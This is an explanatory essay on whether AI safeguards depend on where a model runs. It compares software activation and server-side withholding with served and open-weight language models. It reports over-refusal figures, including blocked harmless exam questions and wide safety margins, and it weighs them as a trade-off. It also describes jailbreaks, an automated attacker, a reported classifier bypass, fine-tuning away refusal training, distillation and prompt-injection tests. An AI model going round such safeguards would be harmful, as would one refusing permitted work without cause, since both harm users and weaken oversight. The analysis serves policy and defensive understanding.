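# Local checks and server-side refusal: does AI safety depend on where a model is run?

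## What is the difference between a local check and a server that withholds something?

Software companies have two main ways of controlling who uses a program. They can build in a check that stops the program from running without a valid licence, or they can keep something the program needs on their own computers and send it only to customers they approve. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar choice. Some keep the model on their own machines and let people use it only over the internet. Others publish it as a file that anyone can download, run and change. Both kinds of developer try to stop people from using their models for harm, such as writing malicious software, and there is a long-running argument in AI policy about how well those efforts still work once a model has been downloaded.

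The history of licence checks is a useful starting point because it predates the argument about AI and people on both sides documented it well. Describing it requires four terms. The client is the program or device in the user's hands, which the user can alter. The server is a computer that the provider controls and the client contacts over a network. A local check is a test that runs on the user's machine and decides whether the program continues. A withheld resource is something the user needs that exists only on the provider's server, so the server can refuse to supply it.

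### Three stages of software activation

The simplest arrangement is the product key, a string of letters and digits that a buyer types in during installation. The program runs the string through a formula and continues installing if the result is one it accepts. This check happens on the buyer's computer without involving the company, so the formula and every feature the check guards must be on that computer too. A purely local check also can't detect that a hundred households have typed in the same key.

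Microsoft added online activation to Windows XP in 2001 to curb key sharing. In a technical bulletin, it estimated that this "casual copying" made up as much as half of all software piracy. A retail copy of Windows XP derived an eight-byte value from ten features of the PC, such as the graphics card, the processor type and the amount of memory, and sent it to Microsoft with a product ID derived from the buyer's key. If Microsoft accepted the pair, its server returned a digitally signed certificate that nobody could alter or forge. After that, Windows checked the hardware locally at each login and required a new activation only if it had changed a lot since activation. An ordinary desktop that had kept its network adapter needed reactivation only after six of the other features had changed.

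Customers could also activate Windows by telephone. They read a 50-digit number to an agent and typed in the 42-digit number they got back. Forty-two digits are too few to hold any useful part of an operating system, so the server contributed only permission to keep using the complete copy of Windows already on the customer's disk.

Less than a year later, Microsoft described a "cat-and-mouse game" with software pirates in an August 2002 bulletin, which Schulman (2002) reprinted in *Technical Details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP*. Pirates had found ways around activation, and Microsoft's first large update, Service Pack 1, contained fixes. Much of the piracy had not required an attack on activation, because Microsoft exempted corporate customers with volume licences from it. Microsoft's investigators found that most pirated installations used one of two volume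 keys.

The same bulletin describes two further tests. Service Pack 1 carried a list of the two product IDs that the pirated keys produced, and would not install on a PC that had either. Both the list and the check were on the user's machine. Windows Update, the website from which customers downloaded patches, checked each visitor's key against a list of roughly a billion valid ones on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it kept the list there because it was too big to ship. This also improved security, because the check ran next to the patches it guarded, on a machine that no customer could alter. It was still far from perfect, since the server had to rely on what each PC reported about itself, and a downloaded patch could be copied like any other file.

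Some programs go further and need their server every time they run. The games company Blizzard did this for online play on Battle.net, its free service for matching players against one another. *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (Smith, 2005), a US federal appeals court ruling, describes the login process. Whenever a player logged on, the game sent the server an encrypted string calculated partly from the key on the game's packaging. If the key was valid and nobody else was using it, the server sent back a signal, which the game needed before it would open its online features. This controlled sharing much more tightly than Microsoft's one-time activation, because the server could check the key again at every login.

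### Why a yes or no is not enough

A key typed in at home and an activation over the internet can fail in the same way, though they feel quite different to a customer. In each case, an instruction in the program decides whether to continue, and that instruction runs on a computer the user controls. Sending the key to a distant server changes where the result comes from, but the program still acts on that result on the user's computer. The digital signature on Microsoft's certificate guaranteed that nobody had tampered with the certificate, but not that nobody had tampered with the program that read it. If someone alters a program so that it no longer checks the result, it runs the same whether the server approved, refused or never received a request.

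In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (2000), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that a company needs trusted software on someone else's computer to control what happens to a file there, and that "There's no such thing". He argued that almost any countermeasure works against the average user, but none works against a skilled attacker, who can study the program and disable its security code at leisure. Once one skilled person breaks a scheme, they can package the break as a tool that anybody can use, and the scheme then no longer works against average users either.

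Microsoft would not have disputed much of this, since it claimed only that activation would deter casual copiers. Schneier concedes that copy protection "keeps the honest honest" and that this is sometimes good enough. A check that some people can bypass may still succeed, depending on whom it needs to stop.

Where a server does exist, engineers have a rule that it should repeat every security check the client performs. *CWE-602*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the error of building a server that relies on the client to protect it. In its example, the client for an address book checks the user's password and, if the login succeeds, sends a request to change that user's address. The server treats any such request as coming from a logged-in user, so a modified client can send one without logging in.

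MITRE sees some value in client checks. They give honest users quick feedback on mistakes and spare the server a little work. They can also help detect tampering, since input that an intact client would have rejected may come from a client that someone has modified. But in 2022, researchers who examined industrial equipment from ten vendors found that multiple vendors had relied on the client for authentication. They reported 56 vulnerabilities in the products, which were of a kind common in power and water systems.

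Designers of online games learned the same rule from dealing with cheats. In *The Laws of Online World Design*, Koster advises, "Never trust the client." Koster later remarked in *How to hack an MMO* (a massively multiplayer online game) that the hacks under discussion all attacked the client, the program through which a player sees the virtual world, rather than the world itself.

However, the rule of moving the check to the server helps only if the server has something to protect. When the whole program is on the customer's disk, a second check on the server protects nothing the customer doesn't already have.

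### What changes when the server holds something

A developer who wants more than a deterrent can withhold the program. Collberg, Thomborson and Low, in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, imagine a small developer, Alice, whose rival Bob wants to extract the valuable methods from her software. Her most secure option is to run the program at her own site and charge customers each time they connect to use it. Bob never receives the program, so he can't take it apart. The program runs more slowly this way, because every operation has to cross the network. Alice can reduce the delay by splitting the program, so that the routine code runs on the customer's machine and only the valuable part stays on hers.

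The same idea works against tampering. In *biànliǎn*, Collberg, Nagra and Snavely consider a client that runs on an untrusted machine while it talks to a trusted server. They assume that the client cannot make progress without the server's service, so "refusing to provide that service is the ultimate punishment". They also describe a range of designs. At one end, all the code stays on the server, and the client sends in data and waits for results. The user then has nothing to tamper with, but the server does all the computing and the user faces delays. At the other end, the client does all the work, and the server can hardly tell whether anyone has changed the client. Most real systems fall somewhere in between.

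SimCity, a city-building game that the studio Maxis released in March 2013, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to know where in that range a product lies. The game required a permanent internet connection even for solo play. PC Gamer's article *Maxis* quotes an interview in which the studio's general manager, Lucy Bradshaw, said that the game moved "a significant amount of the calculations" to the company's servers and could not run offline without a lot of engineering work. Players suspected that this explanation was a cover for a licence check. Then someone removed a timed test for the connection, and the game kept running offline.

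Maxis answered on 15 March. In *SimCity Update*, Bradshaw (2013) wrote that the servers kept the state of each region of neighbouring cities up to date, ran a global market for resources, passed gifts between players, stored saved games and checked that saved cities were legitimate. Bradshaw answered "Yes" to the question of whether the studio could have built a limited offline mode, and explained that it had not fitted the studio's vision. Azzer, the modder who had got the game running offline, was unimpressed. According to MCV's *Bradshaw’s "straight answers" challenged by SimCity modder*, Azzer had analysed the traffic between game and server and reported that the servers did no calculations a home PC could not do. Azzer said that they mostly sent a few raw numbers about each city, such as its spare power, and that an offline mode for a whole region would be easy.

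Maxis eventually built an offline version of SimCity. Fox (2014), the lead engineer, confirmed in *Engineering SimCity for Offline Play* that somebody had removed the time check soon after launch. The altered game still could not save a city or exchange anything with the other cities in its region, because the code for both was on the server. To make the game work offline, the team had to rewrite server software in another programming language, move the regional simulation onto the player's machine and rework saving and loading. Fox put the total time at more than six and a half months.

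Azzer was right that an ordinary PC could do the servers' work, since ordinary PCs eventually did it, but Fox was also right that the copy people had bought did not contain the means to do it. Fox had an employer to defend, but the description of what the altered game lacked is specific, and players could easily have contradicted it. The connection test was a local check and was removed almost at once. Removing it did not supply the regional simulation or the saved games, which were withheld resources. To get those, players had to write the missing parts, which was difficult but possible.

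### Rebuilt servers

Volunteers have often been willing to do that work. In the Battle.net case, a group of hobbyists frustrated by faults in Blizzard's service wrote a substitute server called bnetd and gave it away. They studied the messages that passed between the games and Battle.net until their own program could reply to the games correctly, and they added player matching and the other features that users could see. The court found that once play began, a player noticed no difference between bnetd and Battle.net.

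The substitute always sent the game an "okay", whether the licence key was valid, pirated or in use elsewhere. Blizzard had never disclosed how it told good keys from bad ones, but the volunteers didn't need to know, because the games acted on the reply and had no way to check which server had sent it. So bnetd got past both kinds of protection, by imitating the permission and rebuilding the service that Blizzard had been withholding.

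Blizzard then sued and won. An appeals court upheld a judgment that the developers had broken their licence agreements and the anti-circumvention provisions of US copyright law. By then, others had used bnetd's published code to build more substitutes for Battle.net.

In a more recent case, withholding a resource worked about as well as it can, and then stopped working. Ubisoft's racing game The Crew depended on central servers and had no offline mode. When Ubisoft shut the servers down on 31 March 2024, the game became unplayable everywhere, even for people who owned it on disc, as 80 Level recounts in *Ubisoft's The Crew Revived Through Community-Made Project*. It stayed unplayable for well over a year, until fans released a replacement server. PC Gamer's *The Crew is set to spring back to life* had reported that the server was complete and due for launch on 15 September 2025.

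Ubisoft's decision bound every owner, including the honest ones, until someone rebuilt the server. The shutdown set off a consumer campaign, Stop Killing Games, for laws against such shutdowns. Washenko (2026) reports in *The EU won't pursue a mandatory game preservation law* that the European Commission declined to act in June 2026, saying that existing copyright and intellectual property law left it unable to force publishers to preserve their games.

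A withheld resource protects its owner only while nobody else can copy it or make an equivalent. How long the protection lasts depends on how much the server holds and how much of it an outsider can work out from the replies. A patient observer can learn a lot from a game server that sends short lists of numbers in a regular format.

### Weights and safeguards

A language model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the model gets better at its task. The weights determine what the finished model does. The program is usually standard, and free versions are easy to find, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

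A served model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls. People reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are served models. The app on the user's phone contains none of the weights. It only sends the user's text to the server and displays the reply, so rewriting the entire app doesn't change what runs on the server.

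An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, as with Meta's Llama models. The label is narrower than "open source" because a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

A safeguard is any measure, inside a model or around it, meant to stop people from using the model for harm. Refusal training is inside the model because it changes the weights, training the model to decline harmful requests. Other safeguards are around the model. A classifier, for example, is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. Providers of served models can also require accounts, watch for suspicious patterns of use and shut out customers who break the rules. Developers who publish weights often attach a licence that legally forbids certain uses but does not technically prevent them.

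People get past a model's safeguards in two broad ways, jailbreaking and fine-tuning. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards without changing the model. It can work on a served model too, because it only requires sending text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which changes its weights. Companies and researchers routinely do it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of a trade. Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it without asking the developer.

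### The analogy as a claim to test

These terms let us state the comparison between software licences and AI as two claims that are precise enough to test. The first is that the weights of a served model are a withheld resource, so no change on the user's side can make the server produce an answer that it declines to produce. The second is that the safeguards a developer ships with open weights are local checks, because they run on someone else's machine and that person can alter or remove them.

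If both claims hold, safeguards on open-weight models would stop people who do not try hard to get around them, but only until someone who does try publishes the result. Safeguards on served models would be much sturdier, but only while the weights stay where they are and nobody else has a model as good. A thief could copy the weights, or a rival could train a comparable model, perhaps on the served model's own answers, a technique known as distillation. Rebuilding a leading model is a far bigger undertaking than rebuilding the Battle.net game servers, but it would likewise make the original owner's refusal less effective, because people could use the replacement instead.

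The analogy between a licence test and a language model's refusal may not fully hold. A licence test is a distinct step that somebody wrote into a program, and the rest of the program works without it. Refusal is learned behaviour. No separate line of code performs it, and the same weights that produce it also let the model write a poem or correct a spreadsheet. This could make refusal harder to remove than a licence test, if removing it damaged the abilities that share those weights. It could also make refusal easier to remove, if a little further training were enough to change a behaviour that a little training had put there. It takes experiments on actual models to find out which is the case. The comparison is close to exact for a classifier that a developer publishes next to the weights, because the classifier is a separate component.

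The other doubt is that activation and AI safeguards serve different purposes. Activation protects revenue. A pirated copy of Windows XP cost Microsoft one sale at most, and perhaps none, since, as Schneier points out, a casual copier might never have paid for the product. Microsoft could therefore call activation a success if it turned a fair share of casual copiers into customers, however many determined pirates got through. Safeguards on an AI model protect third parties, who never agreed to the developer's terms and may not know that the model exists. For the gravest harms, the users who matter are the few determined to cause them, and local checks have always been worst at stopping determined users. A safeguard that deters nine misusers in ten might be well worth having against harassment or petty fraud, but if the misusers are trying to cause mass casualties, the one it fails to deter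 could still kill many people.

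## How do safeguards on a served model work?

A company that serves a model handles every request on its own computers. It can check who is asking, screen the request, stop an answer before the user sees it and search weeks of stored conversations for patterns that no single request reveals. It can also close the user's account. Large developers combine these measures because each misses things that another might catch.

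Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are a useful example because they are one model offered as two services. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report published the same day, confirms that they have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are again a single model with two levels of safeguards.

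One reason for the split is the model's skill at attacking software. In one test, Anthropic gave its models a collection of crashes in a version of the Firefox browser with known flaws. The task was to turn a crash into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, previously the strongest model Anthropic offered to everyone, did so in about 22. The test left out several of the browser's defences, so both models would do worse against a real browser.

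Suppose a security tester, someone companies hire to break into their systems and find weak points, asks Claude for an exploit of this kind. The answer depends on a series of checks, starting with the tester's account.

### Who is asking

Ordinary accounts get Fable 5 with all its safeguards on. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving its strongest models to organisations that defend important software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying for access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to more than 200 companies and governments by June.

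A provider has to decide whom to trust before it exempts anyone from a safeguard. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic said that it vetted such users manually, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its own systems. The customer's security matters because anyone who steals an exempt customer's login also gets the exemption. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Glasswing members also have to meet strict security requirements.

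Exemptions can be partial, because a provider can adjust each safeguard separately for each customer without training a new model. At launch, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones, while Glasswing's security teams got a version with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Security teams can also apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first offered reduced safeguards on Anthropic's weaker models. By November it also covered the Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

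A provider can also let a customer use a strong model for only one task. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August 2026 that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. These customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws without getting general-purpose access to it.

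OpenAI has a similar system. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) reports was the first model it rated as highly capable at cybersecurity under its own risk framework. It later vetted security researchers and organisations and offered them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which Axios says they could use to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks. Unrestricted access goes only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

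An alternate version of GPT-5.5 could differ from the public one in its training, the screening around it, or both. The distinction matters little to a customer, since the provider runs both the model and the screening. In each company's system, a tester's chances of getting an exploit depend first on what the tester's employer has proved about itself.

### Screening the conversation

Suppose the tester has only an ordinary account and sends the request to Fable 5, which has two screening stages. The first stage works on the model's own calculations. While a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anthropic trains a probe, a small program that looks for suspicious patterns in those numbers, and runs it on all traffic. The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

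If the probe flags a conversation, the conversation goes to the second stage, a language model classifier. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. To train the cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and added variations that imitated jailbreaks. Anthropic then had automated systems attack the classifier and trained it further on those attacks. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works through many steps on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

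The screening covers whole conversations, and a harmful purpose may take a while to show. Anthropic tried it on ExploitBench, a public set of tests in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns (a turn is roughly one step of the model's work). That is a high catch rate, but a user could get a fair amount of help before the block. ExploitBench also states its task openly, so the result is little evidence of how well the screening copes with someone who disguises their purpose.

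If the screening lets a request through, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training. That training is part of the weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both have it, and it stays in place when Anthropic lifts the outer safeguards for a vetted customer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the September 2026 versions, reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as the company's other recent models did.

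Refusal training alone does not seem to be enough. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to persuade a model to complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again after each block. It succeeded on most of the tasks against Opus 4.6, an earlier model with no classifier to block hacking requests. It succeeded on 57% against Opus 4.8, which had weaker blocks, and 5% against Fable 5. The drop from 57% to 5% is hard to explain without the classifiers, but the models differ in other ways and many of the tasks were very simple, so the results don't show exactly how much the classifiers add.

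Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers look for harmful answers as well as harmful requests. This lets the provider catch a harmful answer even when the request looked innocent. For instance, the tester might paste in some code and ask only why it crashes. If the reply began to turn into an exploit, the provider could stop it there.

### What the user gets instead

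When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a block and a code for the reason by default, but can choose to have a weaker model answer. With this hand-over, a user whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets a competent reply. It makes sense only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer whatever the stronger one may not. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did, because the classifiers triggered consistently across its cybersecurity tests.

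The tester with an ordinary account can therefore expect roughly the performance of Opus 4.8, which produced a working exploit in fewer than one in ten attempts on the Firefox test. A Glasswing member who sends the same request to Mythos 5 can expect a working exploit in nearly nine in ten attempts. Both requests go to the same weights. The results differ because of software around the model, which runs on machines that neither customer can alter.

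Rewriting the app would not help the tester, because an app that ignored the block would still have no answer to display. To get an answer, the tester has to send the server something different, such as a cleverer prompt or a stolen login.

A provider can also use its control over a model without telling users. Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Fable 5's classifiers cover distillation and requests for help with building leading AI models. Anthropic included the last category because it worried about speeding up other developers who might take fewer precautions. In the first days after the launch, Fable 5 did not block these requests or hand them over. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic instead made the model's answers worse, through methods such as altering the prompt, and did not tell the user.

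The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and many developers were angry. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had replaced the hidden measure with the ordinary hand-over and notice. It could do so quickly because users didn't have to install an update. Users can't tamper with a server, but they can't inspect it either, and they found out about the hidden measure only because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

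Anthropic reported early on that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were harmful. The rate also varied widely between users. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist might have triggered the safeguards repeatedly while a novelist never did.

Independent testers found the same problem. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. These were exam questions, so nearly all of the blocked ones must have been harmless. Handing over to Opus 4.8 reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% where Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6%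 where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of that gap may reflect differences in difficulty.

### Where to draw the line

Cybersecurity requests are hard to screen because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. After the launch, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four categories and explains how Fable 5 should treat each.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
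|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
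| Benign use | Writing secure code, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The tester's request for an exploit is high-risk dual use. A bank's security team and a person trying to rob the bank could send the same words, differing only in who they are and whether the bank has agreed. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably tell them apart, since anyone can claim to have permission. Providers can get this information by vetting accounts, which is why they pair strict public services with looser ones for approved customers.

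The boundary between the two middle categories depends partly on other companies' models. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but it sees a benefit in letting Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many models can find. As rival models improve, flaws move from the first group to the second without any change in Fable 5. In September, Anthropic went further and allowed Fable 5.1 to search for flaws in general, while still redirecting requests to write exploits or carry out break-in tests. It expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from allowing more kinds of requests, so it does not measure how much the classifier improved at telling good requests from bad.

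A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. With this margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. It knew this would frustrate users but preferred that to holding back the whole model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so they may unlock only harmless requests that the classifier had been blocking. Anthropic argues that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were minor in this way. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it did find that several weaker models could do what Fable 5 did under the best-known of these jailbreaks.

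### What a wider margin costs

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It stops 990 harmful requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 19,980 harmless ones. About 1 in 21 of the 20,970 blocked requests is harmful.

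So a classifier can label 98% of requests correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it blocks, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. In this example, a user whose request is blocked has probably done nothing wrong, and a provider that closed accounts after a single block would mostly be punishing innocent people.

Suppose the provider widens the margin until the classifier catches 99.5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless ones (these figures are also invented). The service then stops five more harmful requests and blocks another 19,980 harmless ones, or nearly 4,000 for each additional harmful request it stops. That would not be worthwhile for nuisance emails, but it might be if a single missed request could help somebody shut down a hospital.

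A second screening stage can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. With the original figures, a slower, more accurate classifier would process only the 20,970 flagged requests, about 2% of the total. If it cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and still blocked all the harmful requests flagged, the service would block 1,998 harmless requests instead of 19,980, and about a third of its blocks would be correct. In practice, the second classifier would also clear a few harmful requests by mistake.

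Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safeguards. In late June, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

The biology safeguards, by contrast, became less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of written rules for telling permitted content from restricted content, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 now usually answered questions about lab results or symptoms itself. Questions about virology, toxicology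 and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

The announcement gives a figure for the fall in hand-overs but not for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. As the invented example shows, both numbers matter, because a provider can always reduce false alarms by blocking less. Without the miss rate, readers can't tell whether the classifier improved or just became more lenient.

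### Looking back over stored traffic

Screening each conversation as it happens can miss an attack that is split across several conversations. Someone who wants an exploit could divide the work into dozens of questions that each look like ordinary programming, then send them from several accounts over a week. To spot the pattern, the provider has to keep the conversations long enough to compare them.

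Anthropic therefore began to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. The rule covered business customers and people who used the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records can also reveal stolen logins. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that some of the misuse the company had seen came through business accounts with stolen credentials, which is hard to notice without a record of how the account normally behaves.

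Many companies disliked the rule, especially those in regulated industries such as banking and health care, where the law restricts who may see certain information. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative for eligible businesses. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of misuse, but any warning goes to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

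This moves part of a safeguard from the provider to the customer. It should work well when the customer is the victim, as when a thief uses a bank's login, because the bank will want to act on the warning. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because a dishonest company would receive the warnings about its own conduct. Anthropic is presumably relying on its choice of customers to avoid this. The classifiers that block requests as they arrive stay on the server in either case.

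### Closing the account

If the provider concludes that someone is misusing the model, it can suspend the account. Suspension is a much stronger step than blocking a request because it ends access to the model for every purpose. It also takes effect immediately, since the user has no copy of the weights. Some of the evidence of misuse comes from outside the service. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it paid other companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked logins.

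A suspended user may come back under another name. Anthropic says that companies distilling its models often use thousands of fake accounts, and closing these one at a time achieves little. So it also prevents people who open an API account after the release of Fable 5.1 from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Distillers had used this combination to extract that reasoning.

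A provider can sort its users only by what it knows about them. When a US government order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

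## Which safeguards survive when the weights are downloaded?

An order like the one that shut off Fable 5 would achieve little against a model whose weights are public, because the developer can no longer cut off access. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China), went from restricted access to public weights within a fortnight. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

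Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. Users no longer had to be approved partners to get the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

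Most safeguards on a served model stop working in the same way once the weights are downloaded. The table also covers licence terms and leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which developers can use for both served and downloadable models.

| Safeguard | On the provider's server | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of customers | Decides who gets which version | Lapses, since anyone can get the file |
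| Screening of requests and answers | Runs on all traffic | Lapses unless whoever runs the model chooses to run the screening too |
| Hand-over to a weaker model | Follows when the screening flags a request | Lapses with the screening |
| Search of stored conversations | Reveals patterns across days and accounts | Lapses, since the developer receives no conversations |
| Account suspension | Ends access at once | Lapses, since the user has a copy |
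| Updates and withdrawal | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who accept them |
| Licence terms | Bind users, and the provider can enforce them by closing accounts | Still bind users legally, but stop nothing technically |
| Refusal training | Is part of the weights | Travels with the weights, but users can undo it |
| Knowledge left out of training | Is missing from the weights | Stays missing unless somebody teaches it to the model |

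### Safeguards that someone has to run

A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights to act as a filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such filters very valuable to release but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. They are therefore ordinary local checks.

Many people who download a model will still want the classifier. A hospital that runs an open-weight model for its patients has good reason to screen their conversations, and the patients can't turn the screening off because the hospital controls it. After a download, whoever runs the copy decides whether to use the classifier, as the developer did before.

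*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, concludes that developers can't apply monitoring, classifiers and bans universally once the weights are public. They can still apply them to their own customers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights and needs data-centre hardware, so many people will use it through a hosting company, which can screen requests and close accounts. But a customer it turns away can try another host, or rent the hardware and run a private copy. In *Open weights, no brakes*, the blogger Vonk (2026) sees this as the real change, because someone who would once have had to join a programme for vetted defenders now only has to pay for the machines.

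Some protections survive a download because the user wants them. One example is resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that the model works for the attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tried 31 published attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, by placing them in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). When CAISI searched for new attacks with an automated system, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American served models.

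CAISI had downloaded the weights and was running them on its own servers, so this resistance came with the download. A user could presumably train it away, as with refusals, but would gain nothing, and strangers could then turn the model against them. Downloading therefore puts at risk only the safeguards that protect other people from the user.

### What the models refuse as shipped

Refusal training is the main safeguard that remains when the weights are downloaded. How well it works before anyone tampers with it depends on how well the developer trained the model, and results so far are mixed.

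CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests, each a single message with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then repeated the test with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 published ones worked best on each model it was testing. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. On these tests, Z.ai's refusal training worked reasonably well.

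The result was very different when the requests didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for the Chrome browser, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some may have been wrong.

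CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. This is the right comparison for judging what an ordinary user can get from each model, but a poor way to judge whose refusal training is better, because the American models also had classifiers protecting them. CAISI also cautions that Z.ai's own API might have given different results from the downloaded copy.

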